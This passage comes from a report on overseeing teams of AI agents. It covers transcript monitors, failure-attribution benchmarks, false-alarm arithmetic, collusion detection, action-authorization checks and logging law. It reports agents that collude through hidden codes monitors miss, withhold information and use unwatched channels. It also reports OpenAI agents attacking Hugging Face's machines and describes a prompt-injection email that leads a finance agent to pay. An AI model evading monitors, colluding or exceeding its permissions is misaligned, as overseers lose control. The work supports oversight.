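There is no public evidence that any company has deployed agents that communicate through caches. The experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Fu and colleagues leave realistic agent work to future research. LatentMAS requires every agent to run on a compatible model, and Cache-to-Cache requires a translator between models, so neither would easily connect agents from different companies. *What is neuralese?*, an undated forum post, reports that no publicly available model is known to reason in internal vectors, though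 this concerns a model's own thinking, not its messages to others.

Outsiders can't rule it out either, because the leading companies don't publish their architectures. A company that runs many copies of one model on its own machines would find the technique easiest to adopt and stands to save the most time and computing. Redwood Research has asked AI companies to report regularly, with outside verification, on how far their architectures allow models to reason or communicate in this way.

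## How well monitors can read a group's conversation

The agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof exchanged 2.7 million messages. A person reading one every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 470 days to read them all. An overseer of a team that size has to leave most of the reading to a program, usually another language model, and read only the messages it flags.

### From a record to a flag

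The simplest monitor scores each message for how suspicious it looks and raises an alarm when a score is high enough. This takes little compute, and it works when one message contains the whole problem, such as a seller's proposal to agree on minimum prices. It would probably find nothing in the invented loan team's first day, because every message was harmless. The problem was that the summary left out the compliance agent's question about targeting overdrawn customers, and a monitor can't detect that omission by scoring each message separately.

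Transcript-level monitoring reads the exchange between agents as a whole. As a procedure, it could have six steps:

1. Capture the record. This means the channel, every version of the shared files, and the instructions and other input that each agent had when it wrote.
2. Join the threads. A question in the channel may get its answer an hour later in a file, from a different agent, with fifty unrelated messages in between.
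3. Extract the decisions and commitments, with who made each one and what became of it.
4. Ask questions about the group. Which constraint has disappeared? Which agent has stopped receiving messages? Which document do the agents now treat as the plan, and who wrote it?
5. Flag the conversation if an answer looks wrong, and quote the entries behind the flag.
6. Pass the flag to a person.

Researchers have tested several of these steps, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on a team of agents. For the loan team, the third step might produce this list:

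| Decision or open question | Raised by | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Send 20,000 letters | Budget agent | In the summary, and later cited against text messages |
| Promise same-day money | Writing agent | In the summary |
| Put the interest rate in the first paragraph | Compliance agent | In the summary and the letter |
| Check whether the bank may single out overdrawn customers | Compliance agent | No later entry |

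A person should see the last row. It doesn't prove that anything went wrong, since agents also drop constraints for good reasons. If the bank employee had already taken overdrawn customers off the list, the question would no longer have mattered. A monitor that flags every dropped constraint will raise a lot of false alarms. Asking who has stopped receiving messages will too, although it would have caught the simulated consultancy cutting off its objectors.

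### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

A monitor needs some idea of what to look for. The best-known list is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), who collected about 200 records of agent teams at work, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They started without categories, then added and merged labels until further records required no new labels. The final list has 14 types of failure in three groups.

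| Group | Types, with their share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Specification (42%) | Repeating steps (17.1%), breaking the task's requirements (11.0%), not knowing when to stop (9.8%), losing earlier conversation (3.3%), stepping outside a role (0.5%) |
| Coordination (37%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%), restarting the conversation (2.3%), withholding information (1.7%), ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) |
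| Checking (21%) | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking little or nothing (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) |

An overseer of the loan team would worry most about agents withholding information and ignoring input, which are among the rarest types here and may also be among the hardest to recognise. Cemri and colleagues point out that a fact can go missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it or it no longer fitted in a context window, and all three can look the same in the record. In one of their examples, a supervisor agent gives a phone agent an email address to log in. The phone agent can see from the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it tries the email address anyway and reports only that the login failed. The supervisor doesn't ask why, and the agents keep failing to log in.

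People don't automatically agree about labels like these. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two people agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When three annotators first labelled the same five records, their kappa was only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions together and tried again on two fresh sets of five, scoring 0.92 and 0.84, which average 0.88. This is impressive, but it comes from ten records and from people who had just spent hours settling what the words meant.

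OpenAI's o1, a language model given examples to follow, then matched the annotators' labels 94 per cent of the time. That figure overstates its accuracy, because most failure types are absent from most records, and a judge that nearly always answered "no" would also agree with the annotators very often. The model's kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74 per cent agreement. It found 77 per cent of the failures that the annotators had marked, and about five in six of the failures it marked were correct.

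The teams in this study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the percentages are out of date. The list is still useful as a set of questions to ask when reviewing a record.

### Which agent, and at which step

A harder test is to name the agent that caused a failure and the step at which it did so. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs, to measure this. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, and counts only the earliest one in each run.

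Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the cases, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own. Language models did badly, identifying the right agent at best 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step at best 14.2 per cent. On the longer logs, which came from a carefully designed team, no method found the right step more than 9 per cent of the time.

Newer models are much better at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked several of them directly. On the longer logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82 per cent of the time and the right step 36 per cent of the time. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 28 logs and, if so, a single log would move them by almost four points. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in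 *CoLFA*, compared their method with ten others on all 184 runs. Their method found the right step in 45 to 47 per cent of runs, depending on the model, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the strongest model they tried, did no better than a smaller one. But they also told the monitor the correct answer to the team's task, which an overseer seldom knows.

Real jobs also tend to run longer. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the original mistake. One team planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. Later checks corrected a different error in the budget but not this one. The researchers' own method, RCTA, found the exact step where the original mistake occurred in 24 per cent of runs.

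| Test | Method | Right agent or role | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, first results in 2025 | Best of three ways of prompting | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs | Direct question to Opus 5 | 67% | 51% |
| Who&When, long logs | Direct question to Opus 5 | 82% | 36% |
| Who&When, all logs | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 66% | 47% |
| LongRCA Bench | RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51% | 24% |

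The 51 per cent for roles in the last row is only 11 percentage points above the 40 per cent that would come from always blaming the role most often at fault in that kind of task.

People disagree about these long records too. When two annotators labelled the same run in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same role 66 per cent of the time and the same step 40 per cent of the time. In 38 per cent of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. The annotators were computer science students, and two experts later settled the disagreements. Even so, a monitor's score for the exact step partly measures how often it matches the experts' choice among several defensible steps.

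Which step counts as the culprit also depends on how blame is defined. Suppose the loan team's letter turns out to be unlawful because of whom it targets. LongRCA Bench defines the culprit as the step that introduced an error nobody repaired, which would probably be the research agent's summary. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the blame at the point where failure became inevitable. If an agent assigned to check the work could still have caught the error, the blame falls on that check, which here would be the compliance agent's approval the next morning. Both answers are reasonable, and a bank trying to prevent a repeat would want to know about both steps.

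### What to put in front of the monitor

Much of the difficulty comes from gaps in what the monitor can read. The Who&When dataset contains what agents wrote, but not the instructions and messages they were responding to. Chen, Wang and colleagues think that nobody could reliably assign blame from those logs in at least 21 per cent of cases. They recorded 220 new failures in full and then hid parts of the record. With the full record, their best method for reading a fixed record identified the agent responsible 66 per cent of the time and the faulty step 30 per cent of the time. With only the agents' output, accuracy was 54 per cent for the agent and 17 per cent for the step. Letting the monitor rerun the team from a suspicious step, to see whether a correction would help, raised step accuracy to 33 per cent.

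This supports the first step of the procedure, because an overseer who stores only the messages makes the later steps harder. Luo and colleagues got better results by showing a monitor less, so a monitor shouldn't necessarily read everything at once.

Their method starts at the end of a run and works backwards. It links each step to earlier ones in two ways. One is a handoff, such as an assignment or a message that names the agent. The other is distinctive content that turns up again, such as a number or a quoted phrase. To count as distinctive, an item that appears in m of a run's n records must satisfy

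ln(n / m) ≥ 1.4,

which means it appears in no more than about a quarter of them. The method keeps every step by the agent that produced the final result. From the agent just upstream it keeps the steps that led to the handed-over work, and from the rest only those that directly supplied either of the two. The monitor gets these steps in detail and a brief outline of everything else.

When Luo and colleagues gave the same models the full log of every step, accuracy fell from 45–47 to 37–39 per cent on Who&When and from 22–24 to 18–19 per cent on the LongRCA runs, where the monitor also had to process more than twice as much text. It therefore seems worth joining the threads before asking any questions.

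Luo and colleagues' method finds links by following names and numbers that recur, so an overseer using it would lose track of information when agents reword one another's reports, as they did in Krishnan's simulated service company. A monitor could treat the disappearance of an important item as a warning, but Luo and colleagues designed their method to explain failures, not to detect omissions.

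Zheng and colleagues found signs that some models' internal numbers contain information about a failure that is missing from their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input, to identify the step that caused the failure. On the short logs, one small Qwen model named the right step at most 14 per cent of the time, while the probe found it 48 per cent of the time. They call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The comparison favours the probe, though, because it was trained on labelled examples of the same kind and the model was not. A probe could do fairly well just by learning what the steps people blame usually look like.

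### Putting events at the centre of the map

Analysts often draw a group as a network, with its members as points and their messages as lines. This diagram shows who talks to whom, so it can reveal that an agent has been cut off, but it is less useful for tracing what happened to an idea.

*Organizations as Networks of Communication Episodes* (Blaschke, Schoeneborn and Seidl, 2012) maps an organisation as a network whose points are episodes of communication, such as meetings, and whose lines are the people who take part in more than one episode. This reverses the usual map, in which people are the points, and gives CCO researchers a way to study many conversations at once.

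Both maps can come from the same data. Let B be a table with a row for each agent and a column for each episode, with a 1 where the agent took part and a 0 elsewhere. Then BBᵀ counts the episodes each pair of agents share, and BᵀB counts the agents each pair of episodes share.

Applying this to agents is an extrapolation, and the loan team shows that it needs a change. Count an agent as taking part in an episode if it wrote something there:

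| | Choosing the customers | Discussing the letter | Saving the summary | Refusing text messages | Approving the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Budget agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Writing agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compliance agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No agent appears in both the column for discussing the letter and the column for saving the summary. The agent that wrote the summary, which went on to govern the work, had therefore contributed nothing to the discussion in which the compliance agent raised its doubt.

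But the map also links the discussion of the letter to its approval, because the same two agents wrote in both. That link is misleading, because neither agent remembered the discussion after the overnight restart. For agents like these, it makes more sense to link two episodes when one used text that the other had produced. On a map drawn this way, only the summary connects the first day to the second, and everything the team did on the second day depends on what the summary kept.

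An overseer could look for such bridges automatically and check them first. The map can't show whether a bridge left out anything important, so somebody or something still has to read the bridge itself.

### Rare trouble and false alarms

Researchers test how well a monitor assigns blame by giving it runs they already know have failed. An overseer usually has to find a few bad conversations among many good ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most of the flagged conversations are good.

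Suppose a company's agents hold 100,000 conversations in a month, and 100 of them contain something an overseer would want to stop. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It therefore catches 90 bad conversations, misses 10 and flags 999 harmless ones, so only about 8 per cent of its flags are right. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, people will spend about 180 hours checking them, mostly on harmless conversations.

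Scoring messages separately can make this worse. Suppose each conversation has 40 messages and the monitor wrongly flags only one message in a thousand. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 per cent. That makes roughly 3,900 false flags. Even if the monitor still caught 90 of the bad conversations, only about 2 per cent of its flags would be right. To get back to 1 per cent of harmless conversations, it could wrongly flag only one message in 4,000.

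This calculation treats messages as independent. False alarms actually cluster, because a conversation about computer security will set off the same alarm repeatedly, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Scoring messages separately helps when several of them are suspicious, but not when no single message contains the problem. For example, a monitor with an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each of three suspicious messages will catch at least one of them 87.5 per cent of the time.

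A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a slower, more careful monitor reads only the flagged conversations, keeps 90 per cent of the bad ones and dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms, people receive 81 correct flags and about 50 false ones. Roughly 62 per cent of flags are then correct, but nine more bad conversations are missed. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both run on the same model.

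Researchers often measure a monitor's quality by its AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case higher than a random good one. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports values of 0.99 to 1.00 for methods that read the internal activity of several agents at once. These values are excellent, but an AUROC of 0.99 isn't enough to work out how many false alarms a monitor would raise if only one conversation in a thousand were bad.

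In one setting of the same study, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes of collusion, so even a perfect reader of the messages would have had almost no evidence of it. In another setting, agents used hidden codes, and strong Claude models could not tell transcripts with collusion from those without it unless they had seen examples of that type of code.

A detection rate also depends on what counts as a detection. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a group of agents discusses a choice between two options and then votes. From some round on, a few of them may have secret instructions to push one option through. The study distinguishes between counting every attempt to collude and counting only those in which all the colluders voted for their target. It also distinguishes between requiring an alarm before the vote and accepting one afterwards. For the loan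 team, an alarm after the letters had gone out would help the bank explain what happened, but it would be too late to stop the letters from reaching customers.

### How OpenAI watches its own agents

OpenAI has published several accounts of its monitoring since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that OpenAI was expanding its monitoring of models' private reasoning. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a four-layer system. Probes read the model's internal activity, a model reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent looks further, and an automated investigation follows before people respond.

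Using several layers makes sense when trouble is rare, for the same reason a second check helped in the example. Probes take little enough compute to run on a lot of traffic, and the more intensive investigation can be kept for cases that already look suspicious. But a case the probes miss may never be investigated. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its current internal traffic. The audits are particularly important because studying the cases a monitor flags can't reveal the ones it misses.

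A company that can stop its agents quickly may still be slow to notice a problem. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, reports that OpenAI's research jobs now stop automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a model's output ends within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In July, agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines between the 11th and the 13th. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on the 19th, six days later, and a faster stop would not have shortened that delay.

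Monitoring has caught behaviour that tests missed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes OpenAI on a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This is good evidence for watching real use closely, but it can't show how much the monitors missed. *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly treats monitoring as one of several measures, each with its own shortcomings.

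OpenAI has also tried reading whole interactions to find problems that no rule anticipates. A post on its alignment blog is based on the idea that users react when a model fails them, sometimes without realising it, and that a reasoning model can detect these reactions and work out what went wrong. The method would probably be hard to apply to a team of agents, because there may be no user in the channel and the other agents often just carry on, as the loan team did after losing the compliance question.

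AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and developers often build them from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). The paper was written for Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that has started a pilot inside OpenAI. monika_j and Hobbhahn want an independent evaluator to test several claims, including that the monitors cover every place where agents work, that they would detect a serious breach, and that they can be trusted.

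Coverage is the easiest of these to underestimate. A monitor that sees 80 per cent of the traffic and catches 90 per cent of the trouble in it catches 72 per cent overall. A monitor that read only approved channels would have missed the agents' message board in July. It is harder to establish whether a monitor can be trusted, particularly if it is a copy of the model it watches.

### What a person should receive

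Even a good monitor's output is only tentative evidence of what happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to suspect the equipment before the agents. A broken software component, an out-of-date test or a missing permission can make a correct action look like a mistake. Developers can check by rerunning the same work with one thing changed to see whether the agent or its surroundings caused the failure. Sometimes no single agent is to blame. For example, one agent may base a plausible but wrong plan on an out-of-date document, a second may carry it out faithfully, and a third may catch the error too late.

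In one comparison described there, the best of four automated judges reached a kappa of 0.76 against human labels, almost the same as Cemri and colleagues' judge. Adding more automated readers does not by itself make the result reliable. The book's advice is to store the machine's proposal separately from the verdict a person signs, and to let that person answer "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes. This seems right, because annotators who read the same long record chose different steps more than half the time.

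For the loan team, a useful flag would put the compliance agent's question next to the summary that left it out and the approval of the letter. A reviewer could then probably tell within a few minutes whether anybody had answered the question, without first deciding which agent was at fault.

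## Overseeing roles, actions and the people responsible

A flag about the loan team's unanswered question is most useful before the letters go out, and even then somebody has to act on it. An overseer can also make such failures rarer by changing who does what in the team, or block certain actions regardless of what the agents have said to one another. The law can hold a person or a company responsible for the result.

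### Giving one agent the whole job

The best evidence on team structure comes from Srinivasan and colleagues, who tried to close the gap that Shen and colleagues had found between teams and single agents. On the sepsis and news tasks, they ran each combination of model and team about 30 times. In the basic team, the project manager gave each of the eight coders one part of the job. The coders shared a folder but couldn't message one another.

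The researchers wanted remedies that would make a team behave like a single agent doing the whole job. Several remedies mentioned safety in the agents' instructions, so the researchers also ran a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. A remedy succeeded if it brought the team into the range set by the two single agents. This comparison makes it harder to mistake the effect of safety instructions for the effect of a new structure.

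Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. A group chat let all nine agents raise problems with one another, but it helped only some models. The researchers also tried peer review, in which a reviewer had to approve each part before its coder could finish. They tried dedicated reviewers, the other coders and the project manager as reviewers, and also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Review probably failed because each reviewer still judged one part at a time, and a part can meet its specification exactly even when the whole program sends septic patients home. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, or to pass its concerns to the manager, didn't solve the problem either.

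Two other changes did better. In one, the project manager made a single coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements and shared it with every coder. The table shows the average gain over the basic team in percentage points, adjusted for differences between models.

| Change to the basic team | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were genuine |
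|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Lead and document together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Only the combination of the safety lead and the document worked reliably, and there were exceptions. For example, it closed only about a third of the gap on the news task with Opus 4.6. The averages also combine very different results across models. With a safety lead, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by 79 percentage points for Mythos Preview but did not change for Opus 4.1.

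A higher safety score isn't always an improvement, because a program that treats every patient will catch every case of sepsis, but at a cost of $4,000 a patient. Teams with both a lead and a document caught more cases than the single agent did, so they may have been more cautious than the researchers intended.

### Who tested the finished program

To measure diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read every agent's full log. It recorded whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, whether that agent saw the program miss patients, and whether anyone then tried to fix it. It also recorded agents that left the repair to someone else or argued that no repair was needed. The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation from the log.

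With Mythos Preview, the basic teams tested the program and discovered harm less often than the single agent did. When they discovered harm, they were less likely to try to fix it.

The researchers then estimated how much of the difference in sepsis scores these behaviours could explain. Let M₀ be an arrangement's gain over the basic team, and M₃ the gain that remains after a regression takes testing, discovery and fixing into account. The explained share is

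(M₀ − M₃) / M₀.

For the single agent this is (0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241, or 84 per cent. The figure is 76 per cent for the safety lead but 6 per cent for the document. A lead therefore seems to help because somebody looks at the finished program and repairs it. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document instead makes each coder more cautious within its own part.

The percentages make this explanation look more certain than it is. The researchers could randomly assign team structures, but not whether agents noticed a problem. The model that labelled the logs also had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to identify a real attempt at repair in a run that ended well. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16 per cent of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically significant.

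Srinivasan and colleagues tried a similar remedy on the consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead with authority over the team but outside its normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, this alone raised the proposals' ethics scores above the single agent's. With most of the newer models, the team had scored little or no lower than the single agent to begin with.

The safety document is close to what Kuhn calls an authoritative text, although applying the term here is an extrapolation. It set out what the whole team should be trying to achieve. The project manager wrote it and so decided what counted as safe, and a manager with other priorities could have written a weaker version. On the Montreal School's account of authority, one might expect the document to have a larger effect when the team had a lead to invoke it. Its effect was slightly larger on the news task, where it added 7 points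 in teams with a lead and 5 in teams without one. But on the sepsis task it added 5 points in teams with a lead and 15 in teams without one. The coders evidently took some notice of the document even when no agent had the job of enforcing it.

In the loan team, the compliance agent had the relevant expertise but no authority over the summary. Making it the lead would have meant making it responsible for whether the campaign was lawful and giving it the power to edit the plan and hold back the letter.

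### Keeping some things from some agents

Waites relies on limiting what agents can see. In his document-writing system, a Composer drafts from source material and a Corroborator checks the draft against the sources, rejecting it if any claim lacks support. A Critic then scores the draft out of 100, with 85 needed to pass. The Critic never sees the sources, because a reader who knows that the evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it. A human reviewer could break this rule, but the Critic has no tool for opening the source files.

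The Corroborator judged 733 drafts over 474 projects and rejected 52 per cent of them. In the 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. A completed project cost 29 cents on average.

In one project, the Composer had to write a literature review from a list of search results that contained little more than titles, authors and snippets. The Composer invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. A later draft that only listed the papers passed the Corroborator but scored 28. The Composer then refused to invent a review and offered four alternatives, and the Critic gave this version 85.

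The design is attractive, but the evidence for it is weak. Waites ran no controlled comparison, so the results can't show whether a single agent, or a Critic that could read the sources, would have done as well. He takes the near-even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of genuine quality control, but a Corroborator that accepted half the drafts at random would produce the same split. The rise in scores shows that the Composer learned to satisfy the Critic, but not necessarily that it wrote better documents. The system also drafted the paper about itself, with Waites directing and correcting it.

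Separating information is also in some tension with the result from the simulated consultancy, where agents with narrow jobs overlooked the borrowers. The tension goes away if the separation applies to checking and at least one agent still sees everything. Waites's Corroborator, for instance, has both the draft and all the sources. An agent with that access in the loan team could have compared the summary with the first day's messages, and would have had a good chance of noticing the missing question.

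### Checking actions before they happen

An overseer can also check what the agents try to do instead of what they say. Before a tool call takes effect, a separate program compares it with a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on such checks. It argues that an instruction to the model doesn't count as a check, because the model may not follow it and there is no record that anybody made a decision.

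A check next to the model can take the task into account, but an agent may get round it by reaching the tool another way. A check inside the bank's printing system is harder to avoid, but it can only show that an approved program has asked to print letters. Surapani and colleagues find this trade-off throughout the field and recommend using several layers of checks.

For the loan team, the rules could limit the mailing to 20,000 letters, block any address that isn't on the approved list and require the compliance agent's approval. These limits would hold whatever the agents had persuaded one another to do. They would work equally well if the agents used a private code or exchanged caches instead of words, which is the main advantage of checking actions over reading messages.

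The loan team's letter would still have passed all three checks, because the compliance agent did approve it. The bank could add a rule that no letter goes out while a compliance question is open. But software can apply that rule only if it has a record of the question. Creating that record requires either reading the conversation or making agents log their questions in a fixed form.

Some harm comes from steps that are acceptable one at a time. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email, but it shouldn't send an email straight after reading the file. Checks therefore have to cover the sequence as well as each step. They may also have to account for time, because permission that made sense at the first step of a job may no longer make sense at the fiftieth.

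Restrictions can also get lost each time one agent hands work to another, much as doubts can get lost each time text is summarised. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment or some other action. The first agent passes this to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was only to read. The payment system accepts the request because the finance agent's credentials are valid.

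Checking actions helps least when the team produces advice. The consultancy that suggested finding borrowers through low-income postcodes only had to send emails and save a document. No sensible rule would have blocked either action, so the problem was visible only in the text.

Having a person approve every action isn't a solution either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this would satisfy the letter of European law but defeat its purpose. If 1,000 agents each needed one approval an hour and each approval took 30 seconds, reviewers would face more than eight hours of work every hour. They would soon start approving requests without reading them. Surapani and colleagues would reserve human approval for high-risk actions such as payments and deletions, and show the reviewer the information that prompted each request.

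### What a company knows

Courts had to decide what large organisations knew long before AI agents existed. A US company can be liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, and lawyers often use emails and memos to prove what those employees knew or intended. Proving liability becomes difficult when no single employee knew enough to be at fault.

The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report such withdrawals but didn't. The trial judge told the jury that it could add together what different employees knew, so that if one knew about the withdrawals and another knew the rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that companies divide knowledge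 among their staff and that the total is what the company knows.

This is the collective-knowledge doctrine. Critics object that combining what different employees know can make a company guilty when nobody in it did anything wrong. Some also think that the 1987 conviction rested instead on evidence that the bank had deliberately ignored the reporting rule. Courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to prove a guilty state of mind. In 2010, another federal appeals court rejected a jury instruction that would have allowed this in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC.

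If courts extended the doctrine to the loan team, the bank might "know" both that it was targeting overdrawn customers and that nobody had checked whether it could. It is unsettled whether a court would treat text held by AI agents as something the bank knows. If courts did, a company couldn't avoid knowledge by dividing information among its agents, even for the good reasons Waites gives. Intent would be harder to establish, and courts seem right to be cautious about it, because separate agents' aims don't add up to a common aim in the way that their facts can add up to a fuller picture.

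In finance, people already review organisations' messages. US brokerage firms have long had to supervise their staff's correspondence under the rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. A firm needs procedures for reviewing emails and internal messages about its securities business, and it can decide how much to read based on the risk. It must record who reviewed a message, when, and what they did about any serious problem. Just opening a message doesn't count as a review. Federal rules also require firms to keep business communications for at least three years.

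These rules make a particular person responsible for each review, which automatic monitoring of agents often doesn't do. But reviewers can only check messages that the firm records. Since 2021, US regulators have fined dozens of firms because staff discussed business on personal phones, where the firm kept no record. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when its agents set up a message board that nobody was watching.

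### Europe's logging rules and Singapore's guide

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. These duties would probably not apply to the loan team as long as it only chose whom to write to, but they would apply if it began to score applicants.

Article 12 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that logging is a separate duty from human oversight. The Act also requires that people can oversee a system effectively while it runs. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

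These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. By then, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

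Even when the logging duty applies, it will let the company that supplies the system decide much of what to log. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reports that the Act sets a minimum list of what to log only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, compared with ten years for the technical documentation. The provisions on documentation and records never use the words "agent" or "multi-agent", and the Act would treat a whole chain of agents as a single system. It does not require a record showing which agent's work decided the outcome.

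Mahale also notes an odd gap in the timetable. Since 2 August 2026, people harmed by certain decisions have had a right to an explanation from the deployer, and providers have had to investigate serious incidents. But for about 16 months, a company may have to explain a decision even though it wasn't required to keep the logs that would help explain it.

Ordinary logs may be a poor basis for such an explanation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures of delegation and oversight. It proposes recording when authority passes from one party to another, when somebody checks the work and who owns the final decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that a decision can be spread across several agents, so no single log contains all of it. When the loan team chose customers, for example, the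 reasons were in the channel, the decision was in the folder and the letters were in the printing system.

Basic logging takes fairly little work to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a tracing system in about 32 person-hours, although the system identified only the customer's organisation and not the individual user. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose private messages and employees' activity to people who have no need to see them. Even detailed logs may show that an agent sent a message but not who authorised it.

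Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, announced it on 22 January 2026. The framework imposes no legal duties, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises its four steps:

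1. Assess the risks and set limits on what agents can do.
2. Make people accountable at critical points.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agents' working life.
4. Inform and train the people who use them.

The last step includes telling users whom to contact if an agent malfunctions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). In October the government added a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). The guidance is still changing. In November a minister told parliament that Singapore was working with industry and other countries on safeguards and standards, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

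Singapore's steps suit agent teams better than Article 12 does, because they start with what agents may do and who is accountable. But they are voluntary, while the European rules will be binding for high-risk systems from December 2027.

### Whether "organisation" becomes an excuse

Even if an agent team is an organisation in the sense that matters to CCO scholars, the company running it can't shift liability for harm onto the team on that basis. A hospital's emergency department is an organisation in the same sense, but an injured patient sues the hospital. A group can be liable separately from its owner only if the law gives it that status, for example through incorporation, and not because its members link their decisions and share a plan.

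Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline denied that it was liable for the mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

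Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when the agents come from several companies. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, points out that a lead agent may choose specialist agents as it works, so no person selected the combination. California's law stops each company from blaming the AI but doesn't settle how the companies should share responsibility. Srinivasan proposes recording at every handoff which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Legislators would also have to decide how to divide liability, perhaps by presuming that the lead agent's developer is mainly responsible.

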